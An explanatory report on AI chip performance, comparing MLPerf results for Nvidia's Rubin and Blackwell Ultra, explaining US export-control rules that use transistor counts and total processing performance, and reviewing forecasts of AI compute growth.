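After a failure, the developers restart from the last saved copy of the model. If they save every 10 minutes and a restart takes 10 minutes, they lose about 15 minutes per failure on average. That is roughly 8% of the time if failures happen every three hours, and half the time if they happen every 30 minutes. Utilisation figures for training often cover only the periods when the run is making progress, so they can leave out this loss.

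A GPU may also reach its power limit when all its arithmetic units are busy, and have to lower its clock rate below the one used to calculate its peak performance. When thousands of GPUs start and stop arithmetic together, they cause a data centre's electricity demand to swing suddenly. For its Blackwell Ultra racks, Nvidia smooths these swings with energy storage and by deliberately wasting power when the GPUs would otherwise draw less.

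### MLPerf training results

The best-known tests of whole AI systems are the MLPerf benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Faster arithmetic, for example from a shorter number format, therefore improves the score only if the model reaches that level sooner.

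Rubin first appeared in the November 2026 round. Nvidia (2026) compared it with Blackwell Ultra on all seven tests, using the same number of GPUs for both.

| Test | GPUs | Speed per GPU, Rubin ÷ Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, language model with 671 billion parameters | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss, language model with 20 billion parameters | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1, language model with 8 billion parameters | 72 | 1.6 |
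| Llama 2, fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion parameters | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1, image generator | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5, reinforcement learning with 397 billion parameters | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4, recommendation system | 128 | 1.4 |

The geometric mean speedup is 1.56, close to the 1.62-fold increase in transistors. The other specifications rose by more: link speed by a factor of 1.7, the NVFP4 peak by 2.3, memory bandwidth by 2.4 and the FP8 peak by 3.5. Training speed rose by less than the NVFP4 peak in every test, so Rubin's utilisation, measured against that peak, was between 14% and 40% lower than Blackwell Ultra's.

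Transistor count matched performance more closely here than in any of the other measured comparisons, but the match may not last. Programmers had been improving software for Blackwell Ultra for more than a year, while Rubin was new. Nvidia has since rerun three of the tests with newer software and reported shorter times for Rubin, although MLCommons hasn't verified them.

*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs cut the training time for DeepSeek-V3 from 16 minutes to about 4, which is 97% of a perfect fourfold speedup.

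Adding GPUs speeds up training less on larger clusters. Blackwell Ultra took 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GPUs in the November round, and 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs in the previous round. Eight times as many GPUs were only four times as fast, so each contributed half as much. Older software may explain some of the loss. Large clusters probably also lose efficiency because they process more examples between adjustments to the model, and then need more examples in total to reach the same quality.

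Comparing clusters of different sizes can be misleading. The 8,192 Blackwell Ultra GPUs used 3.9 times as many GPU-minutes as the 1,024 Rubin GPUs, but with equal numbers of GPUs, Rubin was only about twice as fast.

### MLPerf inference results

MLPerf's inference tests measure how many requests or tokens a system can process per second. In an offline test, all the requests are available at the start, so the system can group them as efficiently as possible. Other tests require the system to respond within a time limit.

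In the September 2026 MLPerf round, a 72-GPU Rubin system was 95% faster than Blackwell Ultra, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), apparently on the language model DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* gives a gain of up to 3.7 times in the same round. The vLLM developers report the 3.7-fold gain for a model that processes both images and text. That gain exceeds the growth in Rubin's transistors, bandwidth and peak rates, so better software or a better arrangement of the work probably explains part of it.

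A record-setting inference run can use only a small share of the hardware's peak arithmetic rate. In April 2026, 288 Blackwell Ultra GPUs generated about 2.5 million tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, or 8,700 per GPU. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so each GPU needed about 0.64 petaFLOP/s, or 4% of its NVFP4 peak. The true share is higher because the GPUs also processed the prompts and calculated attention.

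Some tests of AI agents, which complete tasks in many steps, show much larger gains. MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark, tests agents on coding and business tasks. Koparkar compares Rubin with Blackwell Ultra on Kimi K3, a large open model, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user. MLCommons has verified the Blackwell Ultra result, but Rubin's is provisional.

| | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
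| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Simultaneous requests | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 56 | 50 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 46 | 1,294 |
| System power, kilowatts | 60 | 101 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |

Rubin generated 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt as Blackwell Ultra and 28 times as many per GPU. The main difference was that Rubin handled 32 requests per GPU while Blackwell Ultra handled one, so each reading of the weights could serve many more users.

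When a system must meet a minimum response speed, a moderate hardware gain can greatly increase the number of users it can serve. At 50 tokens per second, a system has 20 milliseconds for each token. Suppose an old chip needs 18 milliseconds to read the weights, leaving 2 for work that depends on the number of users. A new chip with 2.4 times the bandwidth reads the weights in 7.5 milliseconds, leaving 12.5. That is about six times as long for the users' work, and if that work also runs 2.4 times as fast, the new chip can serve 15 times as many people. If the required speed were lower, the old chip would have more time to spare and the new chip's advantage would be much smaller.

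Other comparisons of agent workloads give different factors. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) describes Nvidia's own test in August, in which Rubin reached up to 30 times Blackwell Ultra's throughput per megawatt. The vLLM post, which Nvidia helped to write, reports 7.8 times Blackwell's throughput per GPU at the same response speed. Each figure may be correct for its own conditions, but none measures how much faster Rubin is in general.

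### Measured gains compared with specifications

Earlier MLPerf rounds allow the same comparison for Hopper and Blackwell. Nvidia trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model three times as fast on 2,560 Blackwell GPUs as on the same number of Hopper GPUs. For DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia reports that Blackwell Ultra had 45% more throughput per GPU than Blackwell and about five times as much as Hopper.

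In the MLPerf Training benchmark, the cloud company Lambda fine-tuned Llama 2 on Blackwell Ultra 1.27 times as fast as the best Blackwell system had in the previous round. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* attributes a factor of 1.12 to the new hardware and 1.13 to newer software.

| Comparison | Measured gain per GPU | Transistors | Fastest dense peak | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper to Blackwell, training Llama 3.1 | 3.0 × | 2.6 × | 5.1 × | 1.7–2.4 × |
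| Hopper to Blackwell Ultra, running DeepSeek-R1 | about 5 × | 2.6 × | 7.6 × | 1.7–2.4 × |
| Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra, running DeepSeek-R1 | 1.45 × | 1.0 × | 1.5 × | 1.0 × |
| Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra, fine-tuning Llama 2 (hardware only) | 1.12 × | 1.0 × | 1.5 × | 1.0 × |
| Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, seven training tests | 1.4–2.0 × | 1.6 × | 2.3 × | 2.4 × |
| Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, running DeepSeek-R1 | 1.95 × | 1.6 × | 2.3 × | 2.4 × |

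The range for Hopper's bandwidth covers the H100 and the H200, which has faster memory. In every row, peak speed grew more than measured performance. The transistor count usually grew less, and it did not increase from Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra, although measured performance did.

Both predictions look most accurate on tasks that suit them. Blackwell Ultra gained 45% on DeepSeek-R1, close to the 50% increase in its NVFP4 peak, although its bandwidth didn't change. The same hardware gained only 12% on the fine-tuning test.

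### Software gains on the same chip

Between September 2025 and April 2026, the throughput of the same 72-GPU Blackwell Ultra system on DeepSeek-R1 rose by up to 2.7-fold. An earlier version of NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* attributes the whole gain to software. The maximum gain is slightly larger than the 2.6-fold increase in transistors from Hopper to Blackwell. The next MLPerf round, in September 2026, brought further software gains of up to 1.6-fold on some tests.

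Software can raise throughput by processing prompts and generating text on different GPUs, so that a developer can arrange each group of GPUs for its own task. It can also pool requests from many users and spread a model's experts across the rack, so that each expert processes more tokens each time a GPU reads its weights. For Rubin, the vLLM developers also divided the weights so that each multiprocessor reads only from the nearest memory.

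Software gains are common in training too. Blackwell's speed per GPU on Llama 3.1 rose by 42% in one round, partly because Nvidia's programmers found a way to train the model in NVFP4 and still reach the quality target. The chip already had the circuits for NVFP4. A score therefore depends on when someone ran the test, and a chip's first results may be well below what it can eventually do.

### Limits of the benchmarks

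Vendors choose which systems and tests to enter. In April 2026, AMD didn't submit DeepSeek-R1 results and Google left out its newest AI chip, Ironwood, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* calls the April results only partially comparable, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different configurations and each emphasised its own strengths. By the autumn, AMD had the fastest DeepSeek-R1 system, a cluster of 512 GPUs, and Google (2026) had published training results for Ironwood.

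Companies tune their systems for these tests, as they do for SPEC's benchmarks, so a customer running a different model may get much lower performance. A company comparing its new chip with its old one also has an incentive to put more effort into tuning the new one, though Nvidia describes its Blackwell Ultra baseline for the November training tests as highly optimised.

Performance figures per GPU also include the effect of CPUs, links, cooling and software. Nvidia notes that performance per chip isn't a primary metric of MLPerf Inference and that the figure is a system's throughput divided by the number of chips. Rubin's gain over Blackwell Ultra is therefore a difference between two complete racks, which have different CPUs as well as different GPUs.

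MLPerf training runs last minutes, while NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* says production runs can take weeks or months on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. A ten-minute test on 5,120 GPUs will usually finish without a hardware failure. At the failure rate Meta reported, a 60-day run on 100,000 GPUs would have more than 2,800 failures.

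## A regulator's use of transistor counts to identify AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, uses export rules to restrict which countries can buy powerful AI chips. Its main concern is to keep chips that could train advanced AI out of China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The legal limits are on a chip's performance, but since 2023 BIS has also used transistor count as a check, because a manufacturer can verify the count more easily than the performance.

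### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers**

The full definition is in BIS's February 2025 correction, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The rate is the peak for dense computation, and if a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them.

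The H100 does 989 teraFLOP/s in FP16, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. In FP8 it does 1,979, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its TPP is the higher of the two, 15,832.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, which are the finned and other three-dimensional types that manufacturers use on modern nodes. The H100's performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4. This measure identifies small chips that are fast for their size, which a buyer could combine in large numbers.

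| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (stricter controls) | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a (stricter controls) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A chip that its maker doesn't design or market for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800.

Multiplying by the bit length removes much of the advantage of short number formats. Blackwell's TPP is 40,000 in FP16, FP8 and NVFP4. Rubin's is 64,000 in 16-bit arithmetic but 140,000 in FP8 and NVFP4.

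The next table compares TPP with transistor count. The last column shows how many transistors a chip with the same performance per transistor would need to reach a TPP of 4,800.

| Chip | Transistors, billions | TPP | Performance density | TPP per billion transistors | Billions of transistors for a TPP of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta) | 21 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 95 | 51 |
| A100 (Ampere) | 54 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 92 | 52 |
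| H100 (Hopper) | 80 | 15,832 | 19 | 198 | 24 |
| H20 (Hopper) | 80 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 30 | 162 |
| Blackwell | 208 | 40,000 | 25 | 192 | 25 |
| Rubin | 336 | 140,000 | 88 | 417 | 12 |

The H20 is just below the limits on both measures, and no transistor count could separate it from the H100.

### The 50-billion warning sign

BIS tightened its performance limits in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule also gave chip manufacturers a list of "red flags", signs that an order might need an export licence. One was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A manufacturer that saw this sign had to investigate the customer's claims about the chip's performance. If doubts remained, it had to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

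The threshold of 50 billion transistors was out of date when BIS introduced it. It would have suited the Volta and Ampere generations well, because at their performance per transistor, a chip needs just over 50 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 4,800. But Nvidia had launched Hopper in 2022, and a chip with the H100's performance per transistor needs only 24 billion.

In January 2025 BIS acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limits. The red flag didn't help manufacturers with orders for such chips. It also worked poorly for packaging, because a customer could order a die below the threshold and have another company package it with other dies.

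According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), the Chinese firm Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei, a banned buyer. The analysis firm TechInsights found one of the TSMC dies inside Huawei's AI processors in October 2024.

### The 2025 foundry rule

A foundry is a company that manufactures chips for other companies that design them. Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that a logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip if it makes the chip on a 16/14 nm or newer node, or with non-planar transistors. The same presumption applies to companies that package and test chips. They can overcome it in three ways:

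- The designer is one that BIS has approved or that qualifies as "authorised", and it attests that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the transistor count is below a limit.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved packages the chip and attests to the count.

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion for exports in 2029 or later.

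The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Intel. Authorised designers are companies based in Taiwan or in certain countries that mostly cooperate on export controls, with no parent company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must give the foundry information about themselves, which it passes on to BIS every quarter. The transistor count therefore matters mainly for designers that BIS knows little about.

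The performance limits define which chips are restricted, so a chip that exceeds them is restricted even if its transistor count is low. The count only affects whether a foundry or packager has to presume that a chip exceeds the limits.

Some wording in the rule is unclear. It gives higher limits for 2027 and for "2029 or thereafter" but doesn't mention 2028. Under one paragraph, companies must presume that a chip is restricted if its count is "below" 30 billion, although BIS wrote "exceeding" in its explanation of the rule, which is the only reading that makes sense. The February correction reprinted both passages and changed only the table of licence requirements.

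Summaries of the rule can also mislead. Until the higher limits begin in 2027, the legal text applies the 30-billion-transistor limit to chips with or without high-bandwidth memory. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), a US trade group, described the rule in its comments as focused on chips that have both more than 30 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

### How BIS defines the count

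The rule uses an "aggregated approximated transistor count", which is the sum of the estimated counts of all the advanced logic dies in the finished package. The count leaves out memory chips such as HBM and any logic dies made on older nodes. A designer can't get below the limit by dividing a large chip into several small dies, because the limit applies to the whole package.

A company can estimate a die's transistor count in two ways. The simpler way is to multiply the die's area by the highest transistor density that the node allows. BIS says this estimate may be much higher than the true count, but if the estimate is below the limit, the true count is certain to be below it too. For borderline cases, the company can use standard design software to estimate the count from the chip's layout file.

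Suppose a node can fit 140 million transistors per mm² and a die measures 250 mm². The first method gives 35 billion transistors, so the die fails. If the layout file shows an average density of 100 million per mm², the second method gives 25 billion, and the die passes.

For a given node, the first method is effectively a limit on area. In this example, any package with less than 214 mm² of advanced logic would pass without anyone examining its design.

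### Why BIS relies on the count

BIS chose the transistor count because it is hard for a customer to misstate. A foundry knows which node it uses and how large each die is, and it can learn from the packaging company how many dies go into a package. But it often can't tell how fast the chip will be. It can't read performance directly from the layout file, and BIS says contracts may forbid it to analyse the file. Performance also depends on choices made after manufacturing, such as the clock rate and how many of the chip's units the designer switches on.

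The second counting method has the same weakness because it requires the layout file. A foundry whose contract forbids analyzing that file could only estimate the count from area.

BIS uses performance specifications instead of transistor counts when a finished product can be tested. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for some sales to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Examples are Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, with about 20,800. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the specifications.

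A laboratory can measure a finished H200 by running it, but a foundry has to decide whether to ship dies that may not yet be packaged. The transistor count is a weak measure of performance, but the foundry can check it, so it may be more useful than an accurate measure that the foundry has to take on trust from the customer.

### A false alarm and a possible miss

Apple's M3 Ultra has 184 billion transistors, far too many to pass the count test. Its GPU does an estimated 30 teraFLOP/s in FP16, for a TPP of about 480. The chip's other processors would have to add nine times as much to reach 4,800, the limit for a chip that isn't meant for data centres. Apple is an approved designer, so its own statement about performance is enough. A similar desktop chip from a little-known company would also fail the count test, and without approved or authorised status the company would need a licence wherever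 the rules require one for restricted chips.

A threshold of 30 billion transistors, applied to true counts, could miss a data-centre chip that exceeds the performance limits. For example, a chip with the H100's density and performance per transistor but only 25 billion transistors would have an area of about 254 mm², a TPP of about 4,950 and a performance density of 19. The simpler counting method might still catch it, because that method overestimates the count.

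A real chip of this size would probably be somewhat slower than this calculation suggests, because some circuits, such as those that connect to memory, don't shrink in proportion. But newer designs get more performance from each transistor. At Rubin's performance per transistor, 25 billion transistors would give a TPP of about 10,400, more than twice the TPP limit. BIS's statement that a chip below the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip therefore depends on designers continuing to build large chips.

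The planned increases would let chips with even higher performance fall under the limits. BIS presumably raised the limits for later years because ordinary chips also gain transistors over time, and a fixed limit would catch more of them each year. But performance per transistor has been rising too. At Rubin's performance per transistor, a chip with 40 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 16,700, slightly above the H100's. However, the higher limits apply only to chips without high-bandwidth memory, and those chips would be much slower than the H100 at generating text.

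### Objections from industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS in March 2025 to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it called unlikely to be used for training AI. The association suggested that BIS could limit the exemption to chips without high-bandwidth memory if it was worried about small chips that had it.

The performance limits give some reason for caution about this request. A 10-billion-transistor chip with the H100's performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 2,000 and a performance density of 19, so it would be restricted if it were meant for data centres. But a buyer would need eight of them to match one H100's peak speed, and connecting so many small chips would make them less useful for training.

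Other objections concerned how the rule works in a factory:

- **Prototypes.** Several designers often share one wafer to test their designs, with only a few hundred dies of each. The association wanted BIS to exempt these dies, or at least to accept the foundry's own count of each die. It also asked for an exemption for chips that foundries make to test their own processes.
- **Timing.** A foundry needs the packaging company's attestation before it ships the dies, but the packaging company can't examine a finished package until after it has received them. It can only attest to the planned design.
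- **Dummy transistors.** Designers add transistors that do nothing, to keep the surface of the chip even during manufacturing. The association asked BIS to leave them out of the count.

Under the rule, an estimate from the layout file should include "both active and passive" transistors, which seems to cover dummy transistors. The simpler method uses only area and density, so it doesn't require deciding whether to count them.

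The timing objection weakens BIS's case for the count more than the other objections do. If the attestation describes a planned package, BIS also has to take the count partly on trust, although it has vetted the company that makes the statement.

BIS expected the January 2025 rule to add only 375 licence applications a year, so it evidently thought that most foundry orders would pass by one of the three routes. In April 2026 it changed only a deadline in the rule, leaving the counting method and the limits as they were.

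### The rule in late 2026

The foundry rule's legal position was uncertain for more than a year. The worldwide licence requirement behind it first appeared in a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that measure. Some lawyers considered the foundry rule unaffected. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, states that the foundry rule "remains in effect".

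In the House Select Committee on China's letter of 6 August 2026, its chairman, John Moolenaar, asked BIS to confirm that the rule still applied. He knew of no foundry that had stopped following it, but warned that a foundry could read the May 2025 announcement as permission to stop. He proposed that BIS either issue guidance or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate licence requirement for foundries.

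BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It kept the presumption about advanced chips but gave designers in countries that need a licence to buy AI chips fewer ways to overcome it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and their options depend on where they or their parent companies are based.

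*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article, reports that BIS sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies. That route is one of two that depend on transistor count, so a low count now helps fewer designers than it did in 2025.

The change soon affected chips that have little to do with AI. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, and the rule threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). Some of these chips use the decade-old 16 nm and 14 nm nodes. Nvidia made Volta on a closely related node, with 26 million transistors per mm². At that density, even the largest die that current machines can print would have about 22 billion transistors, well below the 30-billion limit. The regulator could have used the count to clear any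 such chip with a single die, so these false alarms come from relying on the process node without also checking the count.

Under the same November rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That limit is equal to about 760 H100s or 86 Rubins. BIS adds up TPP and not chips, so it takes fewer of the newer, faster chips to reach the limit.

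Authorised designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approved status, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. Those that apply can keep their authorised status for 180 days while BIS considers the application. Those that don't will lose the right to vouch for their chips' performance, and their foundries will have to rely on the transistor count where the rules still allow it. BIS is accepting comments on the November changes until 19 January 2027.

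## Forecasts of AI hardware from transistor counts and from direct trends

The fastest AI supercomputer of March 2025 had 57 times the peak speed of the fastest one in 2019, but each of its chips had less than four times as many transistors as a chip in the older machine. Most of the growth came from factors that a forecast based on transistor counts leaves out, above all the number of chips.

### The four factors

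The computing power available for AI is the product of four quantities:

**usable compute = number of chips × transistors per chip × peak FLOP/s per transistor × utilisation**

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The fastest in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine with Nvidia V100s. In March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI, with Hopper H100s and H200s. The last column divides the growth between the factors on a logarithmic scale.

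| | Summit (2019) | Colossus (2025) | Growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7.2 × | 49% |
| Transistors per chip, billions | 21.1 | 80 | 3.8 × | 33% |
| 16-bit peak FLOP/s per transistor | 5,900 | 12,400 | 2.1 × | 18% |
| Total 16-bit peak, petaFLOP/s | 3,460 | 198,000 | 57 × | 100% |

A perfect forecast of the 2025 transistor count, used alone to predict computing power, would have given a 3.8-fold gain, which is too low by a factor of 15. Assuming a doubling every two years would have given a gain of nearly nine times, which is too high for the count and still far too low for computing power.

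The table lists peak rates, which don't account for utilisation. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% utilisation for large training runs, and at that level Colossus would sustain about 79,000 petaFLOP/s.

The number of operations in a training run also depends on how long it lasts. The largest runs became 1.4 times as long each year from 2019 to 2025. If that continued, they could take 16 months in 2030, so more of the future growth in operations will probably have to come from hardware.

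### How fast the factors have grown

Pilz and colleagues estimated yearly trends from 57 systems that ranked among the ten fastest in the world when they started running. Total 16-bit performance grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 1.8), as did the performance of each chip (1.5 to 1.7).

Across all AI chips, 16-bit performance grew by a factor of 1.38 a year, more slowly than in the leading systems. The researchers think this is because the owners of those systems mostly buy the best chips. Their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and companies reveal less about their systems than governments do.

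The number of chips shipped can change much faster than the design of any chip. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips (TPUs), shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so each chip was on average only about 20% faster.

Peak FLOP/s per transistor has hardly changed in 16-bit arithmetic since Hopper, but has doubled in FP8. Utilisation in training shows no comparable upward trend. However, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity estimate includes improvements in memory and in the links between chips, which peak FLOP/s leaves out.

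### Computing power sold and performance per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is down from about sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT.

This rate happens to match the growth of the leading supercomputers, but it measures something different. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers chips from the largest designers and converts each to "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak dense 8-bit performance by the H100's. It is meant to count all the chips these makers have delivered, including those not yet running.

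The figure also covers only new chips, not all chips in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that newly installed computing power in 2025 was 2.7 times the 2024 amount, while the total stock tripled. The stock triples when a year's additions are twice the stock at the start of that year, regardless of how much was added the year before.

Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* calculates this by dividing the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips sold in a quarter by the amount buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Trends in TPP can differ from trends in H100-equivalents. Blackwell Ultra has the same 8-bit peak as Blackwell, so it counts as the same number of H100s, but its faster NVFP4 arithmetic gives it a TPP of 60,000 instead of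 40,000.

If computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending must grow about 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending add up to roughly $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a 1.6-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the growth in computing power therefore came from higher spending.

The 49% average combines two periods of very different growth. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. A forecast based on either period alone would have been very different. The data end before Rubin went on sale.

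The average also depends on whose chips people buy. Google's TPU v6e provides 3.3 times as much TPP per dollar as Blackwell, but Epoch AI values the TPU at what Google pays its suppliers, while Blackwell's price includes Nvidia's profit. If Google's share of the market grew, measured performance per dollar would rise even if no chip improved.

Cheaper transistors account for little of the gain in performance per dollar since 2016. Blackwell Ultra has 13.6 times as many transistors as Nvidia's Pascal-based P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, so a dollar buys 2.5 times as many transistors as it did nine years earlier. It buys about 37 times as much performance, so performance per transistor rose about 15-fold.

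### Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's GPU model

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, tried to predict when GPUs would stop improving. The researchers used data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and considered 21 features that might explain peak FP32 speed without Tensor Cores. They rejected transistor count because they regarded it as a consequence of smaller transistors, which they already measured by process node. Their final model uses the node and the number of cores:

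**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(node in nanometres)**

Doubling the number of cores raises the predicted speed by 89%, and halving the node length raises it by 32%. Together the two variables explain 95% of the variation in the logarithm of speed. The number of cores alone explains 94%, as expected from the definition of peak speed, and the node length alone explains 51%.

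Hobbhahn and Besiroglu made their forecast by extending the trends in both features to a limit. They assumed that transistors could not shrink much below 0.7 nanometres, close to the size of a silicon atom. After that, designers could add cores only by giving each one fewer transistors, until a core had too few to work well. The model predicted that FP32 speed would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 teraFLOP/s.

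It is too early to test the predicted date, but GPUs have already entered the predicted range of speeds. AMD's MI325X reached 160 teraFLOP/s in 2024, and Nvidia's Rubin reaches 130. Nvidia's FP32 speed has grown more slowly than the model's trend for top GPUs, which doubles every 2.7 years. On that trend, the H100's 67 teraFLOP/s in 2022 would have grown to about 190 by 2026.

Transistor density rose from Hopper to Rubin, so transistor size doesn't explain this shortfall. Nvidia used many of the new transistors for low-precision matrix arithmetic, which the model excludes. Rubin's 16-bit matrix peak of 4,000 teraFLOP/s is four times the top of the predicted range. The forecast may prove accurate for FP32 and still be of little use for predicting AI performance.

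A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Predicting GPU Performance* raised a serious objection, recommending transistor density instead of node names. The paper found a strong correlation between node names and real transistor dimensions in its data. But the names no longer match real lengths, so a node named "0.7 nm" wouldn't have transistors the size of an atom. The model also leaves out stacked chips, which could add transistors without shrinking them.

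### Cotra's hardware prices

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford enough computing power to train an AI that could transform the economy. Cotra projected the price of computing directly, without using transistor counts, and assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025 and that the price would halve every 2.5 years.

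In 2022, Cotra raised the 2025 figure about tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists three reasons. The first, and the only one related to transistors, is that Cotra had based the original figure on the V100, when the A100 was two to three times as powerful. The second is that large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price Cotra had used, and the third is that utilisation had risen from about a third to a half. Taking 2.5 for each of the first two corrections and 1.5 for the third gives a combined factor of about 9.

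Epoch AI's prices allow a rough check of Cotra's forecasts. An H100 bought for $26,000 in 2025 and used for three years at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. Blackwell performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁸, or twice that in FP8. Including electricity and the rest of the server would lower these figures. Cotra's original forecast was too low by a factor of at least three, and the revised one was about right.

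"Superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, did worse on the starting price. In a 2022 tournament, their median forecast for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, with prices then halving every 4.1 years. Their forecast differed from Cotra's partly because the tournament question asked about retail prices and ignored savings specific to machine learning. In 2023, Hadshar compared both forecasts with an Epoch AI estimate and found that both were already inaccurate, though Cotra's revised figure was closer.

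If the price of a given amount of computing halves every 2.5 years, performance per dollar grows by 32% a year. If it halves every 4.1 years, the growth is 18%. Measured growth since 2023 has been faster than either forecast, at 49% a year, but that period is too short to settle the long-run rate, because both forecasts extend for decades. A co-author of the GPU model said in the LessWrong discussion that a halving time of 2.5 years was probably not conservative enough in the long run.

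Cotra had called the report's hardware price forecasts the "most likely to be knowably mistaken", but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that they were fairly close, as were the spending forecasts. The largest error was in the efficiency of algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by 30% a year. The article puts the actual rate at about 200%.

A more recent forecast based on direct trends has already proved too low. Pilz and colleagues extended their supercomputer trends to 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and 1 million in June 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.5 million by November 2026. To convert chips to H100-equivalents, Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit speeds here and Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds, but both give the same result for Hopper and Blackwell chips.

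### Roadmaps for more transistors

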